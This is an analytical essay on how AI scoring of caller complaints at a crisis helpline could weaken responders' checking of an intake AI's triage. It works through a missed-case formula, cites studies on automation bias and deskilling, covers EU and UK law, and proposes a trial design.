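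The registry entry, *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, lists 81 participants and a completion date of 30 October 2025. Under the registered plan, all counsellors would work as usual for four weeks. A random half would then receive the AI's feedback for twelve weeks, while the others continued with ordinary supervision and got the tool later. Searches in December 2026 found no published results. Delays of more than a year are common in research, so the lack of results is only weak evidence about what the trial found.

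Under the plan, the AI that coaches the counsellors also scores their calls, so a higher score might mean better counselling or better knowledge of what the AI looks for. A short survey of callers provides a separate check. The plan has no phase in which counsellors lose the feedback, so the results can't show how much of any improvement would last.

None of these studies trained anyone to catch an AI's mistakes. In the closest example from da Silva and colleagues' review, medical students interviewed simulated patients and correctly judged how suicidal the patients were in 67% of cases. The study had no baseline, so this figure shows how hard the judgement is for beginners but not whether practice improved it.

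### What a complaint can teach

The Ashby Line has both kinds of AI. The intake AI does the task, and the complaint AI comments on how a person did it. Complaint scoring therefore seems to belong with ClientBot and LyssnCrisis, and should build skill or at least not harm it.

As a way of teaching, though, complaint scoring has little in common with the feedback the debt collectors received. Every day, they were given better wording for each mistake. Nora gets about six complaints a year, each with a score and a label but no suggestion of what she should have said.

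Complaints also give the nurse a lopsided picture of her own judgement. When she rings people with jaw pain and indigestion, nine in ten are well, and a few of those will complain. She hears about the one in ten who is ill only if the hospital or a grateful family gets in touch. If she rings nobody, she hears nothing. A nurse who learned from this record would conclude that jaw pain is a false alarm, and each complaint would make her more sure.

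Nora could be deskilled this way by practising with misleading feedback, whereas Bainbridge's operators get worse because they practise too little. The two would look the same on Wang and Baiocchi's measure, since either would make her miss cases that she would otherwise have caught. No study found so far tests whether complaints, scored by an AI or by anyone else, change what a responder can recognise. The counselling experiments make it plausible that feedback can change a specific habit quickly, and nothing in them suggests that the feedback has to be right to do so.

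Complaint scoring could also reduce Nora's practice indirectly. In the example of her spare hour, scoring her courtesy halved the time she spent on closed records. Those records are the only place she still encounters callers who sound routine but are not, so she would also get half as much practice at finding them.

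## When these responses weaken the whole safety net

A helpline could accept that Nora finds fewer of the intake AI's mistakes if she also became better at helping the callers whom the AI passes on. The worry about complaint scoring is therefore a claim about the whole service, and it rests on three premises:

1. AI-mediated feedback about complaints changes what responders do.
2. The change lowers their catch rate.
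3. The service loses more serious cases this way than it gains from better handling of the cases that the AI flags.

If all three premises are true, the safety net misses more serious cases than before. No study found so far measures both the loss and the gain at a service that scores complaints, so support for each premise has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether responders change, and for the worse

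Responders may not react, since each gets few complaints. Chicago police officers mostly kept up their activity under tighter oversight, and the Missouri crisis counsellors bent new rules in their callers' favour. But officers in Los Angeles did cut back once even a baseless complaint could stall a career, so the first premise depends on how much a complaint can harm an innocent responder.

Even if Nora reopens fewer contacts, her catch rate need not fall, because the ones she skips may be trivial. People who back up an AI may also keep stepping in when they gain nothing by it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI that handled standard chats, while they answered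 their other chats themselves. Another 345 workers answered all their chats themselves. Pay for standard chats depended only on how many there were, so stepping in on one earned a worker nothing extra.

The workers nevertheless took over 12.3% of the AI's 11,069 chats before the monitoring software called them in. Customers in those chats were 3.2 percentage points less likely to return with the same problem within a week than customers in similar chats handled entirely by a person, although this difference could be due to chance. Across all chats, the share of customers who came back did not change, so by that measure the safety net did not weaken.

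In 954 of the experiment's chats, however, the software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated. Workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers, and repeat contacts were six points higher than in comparable chats without the AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of recovery. On the Ashby Line, callers like these would be among the most likely to complain. Nobody used AI to score complaints in the Taobao chats, so the workers' readiness to step in is evidence only about backstops who do not face that pressure.

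### Counting the missed cases

The earlier formula for missed cases assumed that responders help everyone whom the AI passes on. To compare the loss with the gain, let N be the number of serious cases, m the share that the AI wrongly marks as routine, e the share of flagged cases that responders mishandle, and c the catch rate. The AI flags N × (1 − m) serious cases, of which responders fail a share e. It misses N × m, and responders fail to catch a share 1 − c of those. So

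missed cases = N × [(1 − m) × e + m × (1 − c)].

Suppose complaint scoring makes the Ashby Line's responders more thorough with flagged callers, so that e falls from 5% to 4%, but slower to reopen closed contacts, so that c falls from 70% to 55%. With 100 serious cases and an AI that misses ten, the line used to fail 4.5 flagged callers and 3 whose contacts were closed, for a total of 7.5. Now it fails 3.6 and 4.5, for a total of 8.1.

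| Per 100 serious cases | AI misses 10% | AI misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before complaint scoring | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed after complaint scoring | 8.1 | 4.82 |
| Fall in catch rate that would cancel the gain | 9 points | 49 points |

In general, the safety net gets worse when

m × (fall in c) > (1 − m) × (fall in e).

With these changes in e and c, the two sides are equal when the AI misses 6.25% of serious cases. Below that rate, scoring helps callers overall.

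This is also the best reply to the third premise. AI is improving quickly, and a service whose AI misses very few serious cases can tolerate a large drop in its catch rate. The arithmetic is sound, but a manager who relies on it has to know m, which requires finding serious cases among thousands of contacts that everyone has treated as closed. A better AI may itself lower the catch rate, since people have less reason to check it.

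A dashboard that shows only e would mislead the manager. Flagged callers speak to a responder, so the service has a recording and notes for each one, and often an outcome. It usually has no outcome for a caller whose contact stayed closed. In both columns of the table, the manager would see the error rate on flagged cases drop from 5% to 4% and conclude that complaint scoring had cut errors by a fifth, even though in one column six more people in every thousand serious cases would go without help. Because e is calculated without m or c, more data on flagged callers would not reveal the difference.

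Real data on AI assistance show gains and losses of this kind. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each item, and the most common answer became the final one. Some worked alone, some saw three answers suggested by an AI, and some worked through the item in parts, most of which the AI had already filled in.

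| | Three suggested answers | Item split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Accuracy overall | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |

Accuracy on the items the AI got wrong is a kind of catch rate, and it fell by about 15 points with both methods. Overall accuracy fell with one method and rose with the other because the gains on the remaining items differed. With the suggested answers, the AI was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the drop on those items lowered overall accuracy by 0.347 × 16.1, or 5.6 points, while the gain on the rest raised it by 0.653 × 7.3, or 4.8 points.

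These figures show that people can lose two-fifths of their ability to correct an AI while their overall accuracy hardly changes. They do not prove that the assistance caused the losses, because Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate its effect. The researchers also chose tasks that were hard for AI, which makes m far larger than a helpline would tolerate, and nobody's work drew complaints.

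### When people and the AI miss the same cases

The missed-case formula has the same form as one that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derived in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* for specialists who use software to look for breast cancer. They caution against assuming that people and machines fail independently. Some cases are hard for both, so a person's success on ordinary cases is a poor guide to her success on the ones the machine gets wrong.

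Suppose that 80 of the Ashby Line's 100 serious cases are plain and 20 are disguised, like the aching jaw. The intake AI misses two plain cases and eight disguised ones. Responders who read these records catch 90% of the plain misses and 65% of the disguised ones, which gives the catch rate of 70%. If the line tested them on a typical mix of serious cases, they would catch 85%. If complaint scoring lowered their catch rate only on disguised cases, from 65% to about 46%, their catch rate on the AI's misses would drop to 55%, but their test score would drop by less than four points.

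A better AI would help less than its accuracy suggests. If an update fixed both plain errors, the AI would make a fifth fewer mistakes, but the number nobody catches would fall only from 3.0 to 2.8. The catch rate would also fall, from 70% to 65%, even though the responders had not changed. Similarly, in Strigini and colleagues' illustration, making the software ten times more reliable on easy cases, which are 90% of the total, reduces the share of cancers missed from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% reduces it to 17.1%.

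Shared failures also make averages unreliable. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such software. The original study had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software, while the six most skilled detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The second figure rests on only six readers and 15 difficult cancers, and the software is over twenty years old. A helpline should still worry about the pattern, because when the AI fails, it most needs its best responders to catch the hardest cases.

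Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before hospitals adopt an AI, they measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 95 and the AI on 75. Both are wrong on 15 cases, compared with about seven if their errors were independent. The clinicians are right on 90.5% of all cases, yet would catch only 80% of the AI's errors. Measuring this overlap takes a great many cases. If audits allowed up to 1.2 times the overlap expected from independent errors, clinicians and an AI whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no published measurement of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

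When people defer to an AI, their errors can start to overlap with its errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an inaccurate AI makes work safer if its errors do not coincide with human lapses, and that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case because it makes them coincide. On the items that Shi and colleagues used, unaided people's errors were less correlated with an AI's (0.41) than two AIs' errors were with each other (0.60). A service that replaced Nora with a second AI might therefore lose some of her value as a backstop, and it loses some of that same value if she learns to agree with the first AI.

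### When the AI changes and experienced staff leave

The worked example also assumes the AI's error rate stays the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviews evidence that commercial models can change substantially, often without notice to users. The callers may change too, for instance when a new illness brings unfamiliar symptoms.

Complaint scoring can make a service more sensitive to such drift. Before scoring, responders on the Ashby Line failed 30% of the serious callers the AI had missed and 5% of those it had flagged, so each extra percentage point of serious cases the AI missed led the line to miss another 0.25 cases per 100. After scoring, that figure is 0.41. If the AI missed 2% of serious cases when the line introduced scoring, the decision was a good one. But if the AI's misses later rose to 10%, the line would miss 8.1 cases per 100, compared with 7.5 without scoring, and the error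 rate on flagged cases would still be a reassuring 4%.

When the AI gets worse, a service can pass more contacts to people, but there may not be enough people to handle them. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service that decides whether to trust the AI on each case or send the case to an expert. The best policy sends more cases to experts when the AI deteriorates and fewer when the queue is long. When demand and deterioration together pass a certain limit, no policy can keep the service safe and also stop the queue from growing indefinitely. The model counts the cost of experts' time and of waiting but assumes the experts make no mistakes. If responders also checked less under pressure, a real service would reach that limit sooner.

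The complaint AI can also drift. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that when an AI judges other clinical systems, its standards can shift after a developer updates the underlying model. An update that made the complaint AI stricter about tone would put more entries in Nora's file even if she spoke to callers the same way, and she might respond by ringing fewer of them.

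The catch rate can also fall without anyone changing how they work. Suppose experienced responders catch 70% of the AI's misses and newcomers catch 40%. If half the team leaves within a year and newcomers replace them, the catch rate drops to 55%, as in the worked example. Newcomers would probably also make more mistakes with flagged callers, so no improvement there would offset the lower catch rate.

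Turnover can be that high in related jobs. *If you build it, they will stay!* cites annual rates of up to 50% in addiction treatment and warns that losing experienced clinicians weakens both oversight and training. The workers in the Taobao experiment had been there an average of 12.5 months. Crisis lines also need new people to keep up with demand, since contacts to 988 rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. None of these sources links departures to complaint scoring, but a link is plausible because people imagining a sales job in Schlund and Zitek's study were more willing to quit when the monitoring was used to evaluate them.

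### Which contacts reach a person

Nora can catch an error only if the service shows it to her. Her catch rate is therefore a product:

c = share of the AI's misses that someone sees × share of those that the person catches.

On the Ashby Line, responders may open any closed contact. Another service might show them only the contacts that its AI scored with low confidence. If that list included 60% of the AI's misses, responders who caught 70% of the misses they saw would catch 42% of all the AI's misses, and even perfect responders would catch only 60%.

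The share of cases that people review can depend on technical choices that people don't usually think of as safety decisions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the set-up were all between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate. Yorke applied the same hypothetical rule to each version, under which a label would go to a human reviewer if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The share that would go to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

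| | Default set-up | Set-up with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of labels not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that reviewers would have seen about 65% of the errors under the default set-up but only about 2% under the other. If they caught 70% of the errors they saw, they would have caught about 46% and 1% of all errors. The gap may overstate the problem, because with reasoning the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. Yorke also didn't test any reviewers, and sorting parliamentary questions is very different from triage. But a helpline that reworded its AI's instructions could make a similar change by accident, and its responders would notice only that their list was shorter.

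Some errors leave nothing in the record for any software to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI that checks American food-aid applications before payment. The AI can spot a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the cheapest approach simulated, staff check the AI's flags first and then review unflagged cases in the ordinary way, which finds some of the hidden errors. Similarly, if the intake AI never asks the man with indigestion about other pain, his aching jaw will not be in the record, and a second AI reading it would also score him a 1. Nora could find out about his jaw only by ringing him.

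Sending more contacts to people also has a drawback, because callers hang up while they wait. *When AI Listens First* (2026) models a mental health helpline where callers first talk to an AI that assesses their risk and offers emotional support, and may then wait for a counsellor. Once the model includes waiting and hang-ups, more accurate triage or better conversation does not necessarily improve results. Under mild conditions, the best design puts all of the AI's effort into either assessing risk or offering support.

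Better triage can leave more serious cases without help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Ashby Line's AI halves its misses from ten serious cases to five by flagging many more doubtful callers. The queue grows, and the share of flagged callers who hang up rises from 2% to 8%. With e at 5% and c at 70%, the number of serious cases without help rises from 9.2 to 13.5, because the line loses more serious cases to hang-ups than it gains from better triage.

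Complaint scoring could lengthen the queue, even if the AI stays the same, by leading responders to explain themselves more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result in which the average wait is proportional to the length of a task multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time that staff are busy. If staff are busy 80% of the time and the extra explanations make calls 10% longer, u rises to 88% and the average wait roughly doubles. The formula treats the team as a single server, so the exact figure would differ for twelve responders. The paper also shows that a reviewer who sensibly weighs her time against the queue will check fewer of the AI's outputs when the queue is busy. Extra time spent on courtesy to one caller can therefore reduce the share of AI errors caught for others, even if the responder is not trying to avoid complaints.

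### Whether falling complaints could hide the decline

Complaints could fall as the safety net gets worse, so they might not reveal the problem. When the catch rate drops from 70% to 55%, responders find 5.5 of the AI's ten missed cases each month instead of seven. If they ring nine people who are well for every one who is ill, they also make about 50 unnecessary calls instead of 63. If each of these calls has a 4% chance of prompting a complaint, complaints about them fall by a fifth, from 2.5 to 2.0 a month. Better handling of flagged callers might also reduce other complaints.

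A service could improve its figures further by leaving out complaints its AI rated as low in credibility. Accuracy rose similarly when Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. The default set-up went from 69.6% to 79.0% without any label changing. The complaints left out might include confused or badly written ones from the callers in most trouble.

Complaints may also fall because callers are getting better help, so a drop in complaints does not prove decline. Customers' opinions can diverge from outcomes. In the Taobao experiment, customers rated chats that the AI completed alone 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale than similar chats with a person, but customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Only 17% of all chats received a rating.

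Outcomes are a better guide, and a helpline could learn some of them from hospitals or coroners, but the numbers are small. In the worked example, the Ashby Line goes from missing 7.5 serious cases a month to missing 8.1, or about seven more people a year. Even if the helpline eventually learned of every missed case, it would need more than ten years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to distinguish that increase from chance.

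## Feedback designs that keep people checking the AI

Without replacing either AI, the Ashby Line can change what a score leads to, who delivers it and what else responders learn about their work. It has less choice about handling complaints, because callers would still make them if it dropped the scoring.

### Coaching that stays off the file

To reduce disengagement, the line could use complaint scores only for coaching. Nora would discuss the call with a trainer, and the complaint would not affect her file or her pay. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss of 4 from a complaint on her file outweighed the net 3 she gained from ringing a caller. If the complaint led only to an awkward half-hour, which she would pay 20 instead of 100 to avoid, the expected loss would fall to 0.8, and she would ring.

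The evidence is indirect because it comes from people who had no AI to correct. In Schlund and Zitek's study, people who imagined having a sales job were less inclined to quit when their calls were analyzed only to help them develop. The debt collectors improved when they received feedback meant only for training, but that experiment did not test feedback that could count against them.

Coaching alone is not enough for a responder who is cruel to callers. A person could investigate allegations of cruelty separately and record only those they uphold in the responder's file. That would avoid the worst feature of the Los Angeles rules, under which even a baseless complaint stalled a career. In a small service, though, it is hard to keep coaching separate from evaluation, because a supervisor who has read the coaching notes will remember them when she writes an appraisal. The trainer and the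 supervisor should therefore be different people.

### A supervisor who judges before the AI does

On the Ashby Line, a supervisor already delivers the complaint AI's verdict. Whether that helps may depend on who formed the judgement. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employed Hungarians to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, which praised their punctuality and asked them to communicate better. Only the account of how the supervisor had produced it differed. These are three of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

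| The supervisor | Would correct the mistake | Would ask the supervisor for help | Effect on motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrote the feedback | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.79 |
| wrote it and refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| reviewed and approved an AI's text | 5.18 | 4.57 | 4.30 |
| sent an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.66 |

Human-written feedback refined by AI did about as well as purely human feedback, with no significant difference on any of the nine measures. There may still be a small loss, because the refined feedback had slightly worse averages on all eight measures that the source affected, and each group had only about 50 people. The third row, which is closest to the Ashby Line, is less encouraging. AI feedback approved by a supervisor did better than unedited AI feedback on only three measures, all concerning the relationship with the supervisor. Participants were also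 reacting to a mild, imaginary review, and 36% of them misidentified how the supervisor had produced it.

The results favour having the supervisor listen to the call, read the intake record and reach a view before she uses the AI to check for omissions or improve the wording. This order also helps keep her from deferring to the AI. Her job is to catch the complaint AI's mistakes, but if she starts from its "severity 3, attitude", she may agree with it as easily as Nora agrees with a 1.

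This design takes up her time, but the line gets only about 72 complaints a year. The seller of Macomb County's software said that reviewing a short call takes an hour and 17 minutes. Even at that rate, she would spend about 92 hours a year on complaints. A service that wants to review every call may have no alternative to AI, but one this small can have a person judge every complaint. A service with thousands of complaints could use the AI to put them in order and still have people judge them.

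Nora should also be able to see the criteria and contest the result, so that she can supply the intake record that the complaint AI never saw. Agents in the British call-centre survey felt less negative about AI tools where they could do this, though the survey did not measure whether they worked differently. One drawback of publishing the criteria is that people write to satisfy them, as the Kaiser nurse who counts her apologies already does. Appeals can also do harm if they drag on, as the nine-month investigations in Los Angeles did, so the line should set a deadline and keep the complaint off the file until the appeal is over.

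### What responders see about their own work

The effect of giving staff their own data depends on which data they get. Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, ran a field experiment with service mechanics at a large American gas utility. Sensors in the mechanics' trucks and devices already recorded how much of each day was productive, supporting or nonproductive, and supervisors could see the figures. Bernstein and Li gave mechanics at four work centres direct access to the same figures for themselves and their teammates, and compared these mechanics with those at seven other centres.

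Nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to the comparison group. Productive time hardly changed, because the mechanics mostly moved that time to whatever was most convenient. They talked more about not wanting to stand out than about doing more productive work. One said that the data led people to "conform, not excel". The effect was larger among those who felt that their supervisors gave them little support.

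The experiment involved no AI and no complaints, and idle time is easier to define than an unnecessary phone call. But if Nora reacted like the mechanics, seeing a page of her complaints would lead her to avoid them, which she can do by ringing fewer people. If the page counted the closed records she opened, she would open more of them, perhaps without reading much. She would learn more from seeing what happened to the people she rang and, where the line can find out, to the people she didn't ring.

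Showing people data on how they use the AI might also help keep them checking it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), most of the 704 participants practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some of them saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%.

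On the Ashby Line, the equivalent might be a private note saying that Nora left 60 ratings unchanged last month and read the caller's own words in 22 of those records. The note would target deference and, over time, deskilling. But checking ratings is very different from the fractions work, in which people asked an AI for answers instead of checking its verdicts. A responder who saw the note could also improve her figures by opening records without reading them.

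### Credit for justified overrides

Complaints penalise the calls that catch the AI's errors. The line could offset this by giving credit for those calls. In Nora's calculation, a credit of 2 for each justified call would raise the net value of ringing from 3 to 5, which is more than the expected loss of 4 from a complaint.

The credit has to reward a sound decision, whatever the outcome. Only one in ten of Nora's calls about jaw pain finds a heart attack, so a credit given only for those would need to be worth 20 to encourage her as much, and it would reward luck. A senior nurse could instead read what Nora saw at two in the morning, without knowing about the hospital's tests or the complaint, and decide whether ringing was reasonable. She would also have to review some of the records that Nora left alone and credit sound agreement, because otherwise responders would have a reason to wake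 everybody.

No study found so far tests such credit on people who back up an AI, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Maier and colleagues also tried a reward, giving 10 points for a correct answer if the participant had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. They found no evidence that the reward changed how people used the AI or how they did on the test. Taobao's workers took over chats from the AI without earning anything extra. Removing a penalty may therefore matter more than adding a reward.

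That also resolves a conflict between remedies, because a credit that raised pay would restore the link between feedback and pay that coaching is meant to cut. The line could simply rule that a complaint about a justified override does not count. It should also check that no other target works against this rule. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

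### Rating the record before seeing the AI's rating

When Nora sees the AI's rating of 1, automation bias starts to make her defer to it. The complaint line could hide the AI's rating until she has read the caller's words and entered her own rating.

In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making participants think before they accepted an AI's advice, including one in which they decided first. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who just saw the AI's answer with an explanation. The designs that reduced overreliance the most were also the least liked. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, which is closer to Nora's work, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether or not it was right, and took no longer.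 When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

A helpline can accept some extra wrong overrides, since most of them only lead to an unnecessary phone call. But every record on the Ashby Line's list is there because the AI rated it 1 or 2, so Nora knows roughly what the hidden rating is. For hiding the rating to be worthwhile, the line would have to mix in contacts that the AI rated 3 or 4 and that colleagues have already handled.

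The other drawback is time. Reading all 5,000 closed contacts for two minutes each would take 167 hours a month, or about 14 for each responder, so the line might require a first judgement only on a random sample. Hiding the AI's output also loses the time that a score apparently saved the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial. Showing the AI's summary without its rating is a possible compromise, although a summary that begins "mild indigestion" effectively reveals the rating.

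### Planted errors

Airports have long used *threat image projection* to help screeners spot threats that rarely appear. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. A helpline could plant records of serious cases with a false rating of 1. This would target complacency and measure the catch rate, which the helpline otherwise has no good way of knowing.

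The best public evidence from airport staff is about a related method, which gives screeners a burst of bags in which threats are common, with feedback on every answer. In 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported on 125 newly trained American screeners who searched simulated bags. Like the volunteers in Wolfe's earlier experiment, the screeners missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare. After the burst, they did better when threats became rare again. Everyone worked through the bags in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

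If the Ashby Line planted 24 serious cases a month on the live list, the share of serious cases would rise only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The planted cases would mainly be useful for measuring the catch rate, and short practice sessions with many serious cases would sharpen attention better. Those sessions may also make nurses readier to ring, just as Wolfe's screeners became readier to report a threat, and this would draw more complaints.

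Planted records also add surveillance. A responder who expects a missed test to go on her file will look for tests instead of sick callers, and the pressure that coaching was supposed to remove will return. The line has little statistical reason to score individuals. Over six months it would plant 144 records, enough to estimate a team's catch rate of 70% to within about 7 or 8 percentage points. Each responder would get only about twelve of them, so the margin for her own rate would be about 26 points. The line should therefore tell staff that planted records exist, show each responder privately what she missed, and give managers only the team's result.

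The planted records must also resemble the AI's real mistakes. The cases that the AI misses tend to be harder than typical serious cases, so easy planted records would make the team look better at catching those mistakes than it is. Anonymised versions of real misses would be best. The software also has to reveal the test before a nurse tries to ring the fictional caller.

### Practice without the AI

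The obvious remedy for deskilling is to have responders do some work without the AI. To counter the same problem in pilots, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let them fly by hand more often. But the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had lost more of their ability to diagnose a failure than of their hand-flying skill, so a nurse's practice should concentrate on noticing that something is wrong.

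Taking ordinary calls without the intake AI would give Nora little practice at recognizing serious cases. She would have to take 500 of the calls the AI now closes, as many contacts as she handles in a month, to meet one serious case on average, and she might never learn which call it was. Unaided calls could remind her what ordinary indigestion sounds like. To practice on the rare cases, she needs old records with known outcomes, and she needs to see the outcome after she judges each one.

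An hour of this practice a month would take 144 hours of the line's staff time a year, during which callers might wait longer. No study found so far shows how much practice a backstop needs. The counselling trainees improved with automated feedback, which suggests that short sessions can change a habit, but they practised replying to a caller, which is easier to score than noticing an odd detail.

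### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies many of its duties to *high-risk* systems. The list in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and AI that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients. If the Ashby Line were in the EU, its complaint AI would probably be high-risk, and so would its intake AI, at least where it decides who needs urgent help. A phone company's chatbot generally would not be, so the Act's oversight duties would not cover the staff who correct it, even if the AI that scores them was high-risk.

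The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for comment until 23 July 2026, classify as high-risk a tutoring platform that combines student ratings and other data into a score and suspends tutors who fall below a threshold. In other examples, a tool that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training falls outside the category, and an AI that polishes a promotion report after the manager has decided is exempt. The law may therefore favour two of the designs above, private coaching and a supervisor who judges first. But the training example concerns quizzes, not real calls, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that a listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemptions.

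The Act also bans most AI that infers workers' emotions from their voices or faces. This ban could cover some software that rates a responder's empathy. *AI at Work* (2025), an analysis by the digital-rights group CDT, reports that the official guidelines on banned practices exempt systems used for personal training if the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect the person's job.

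The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, and an employer must tell workers before using it on them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period.

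Neither article requires anyone to measure the catch rate. A service could train its overseers, give them an override button and keep every log while they caught none of the AI's errors. Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To show that it met this standard, a service would need some estimate of what its overseers catch.

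The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to a right to contest a score. It gives people information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions about their working conditions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). These rights cover people who work through digital platforms, such as a counsellor who takes chats through an app, but not an ordinary employee like Nora. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had listed three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to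 be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mainly on data-protection law. Under rules introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them and let them put their case, get a person to intervene and contest the decision. An automatic entry on Nora's file might not count as a significant decision by itself, and the rules wouldn't apply to a later review decision in which a supervisor was meaningfully involved. British law doesn't require a catch rate either.

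### A trial of the whole arrangement

A network of helplines could test whether AI complaint scoring weakens the backup that people provide for the AI. Suppose each team has twelve responders and uses the same intake AI, and people handle the complaints for the first three months. A random half of the teams then switches to AI scoring for a year. The network should randomise whole teams because colleagues share a supervisor and talk about their complaints.

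Both groups must keep the same consequences for a given severity. If a complaint scored 3 went on the file only in the AI group, the trial could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the file. The results from Los Angeles suggest the file may matter more, so a larger trial could also randomise whether complaints go on the file.

The network would plant 24 wrongly closed records a month in each team's list and count any that nobody opened as missed. Neither responders nor managers would see the results until the trial ended, because feedback on missed records could itself raise the catch rate. An independent committee would monitor the results and stop the trial if responders began to miss far more of the planted records. The main comparison would use the last six months, since tennis umpires took more than a year to adjust fully to Hawk-Eye.

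The trial would measure three other things:

- **Overrides.** Nurses who did not know which group a responder was in would judge a sample of overrides and of ratings left unchanged, because a fall in overrides could mean less waste or less care.
- **Unaided skill.** At the start and the end, responders would assess old records without the AI's rating or summary, with a bonus for accuracy so that low motivation did not look like lost skill. Both groups work with the intake AI, so this would show what complaint scoring does to skill, not what the intake AI does.
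- **Errors with flagged callers.** Actors would play some callers whom the AI had passed on, because the missed-case formula depends on these errors as well as on the catch rate.

For the sample size, let p₁ and p₂ be the catch rates in the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

planted records = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

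For a fall from 70% to 60%, the formula gives about 353 records. It treats every record as independent, but members of a team share habits, so the number must be multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Here n is the number of planted records per team, 144, and ρ measures how alike results are within a team. I found no published value of ρ for catch rates, so the table gives the number of teams needed in each group for three assumed values.

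| ρ | To detect a fall from 70% to 60% | To detect a fall from 70% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 teams | 5 teams |
| 0.05 | 20 teams | 10 teams |
| 0.10 | 38 teams | 17 teams |

With the middle value, detecting a fall of ten points takes about 40 teams, or 480 responders, plus a few spare teams in case some drop out. Planting twice as many records would reduce each group by only one team, so testing people more often would help little. The Ashby Line has one team and could not run this trial alone, but the American 988 network has more than 200 centres.

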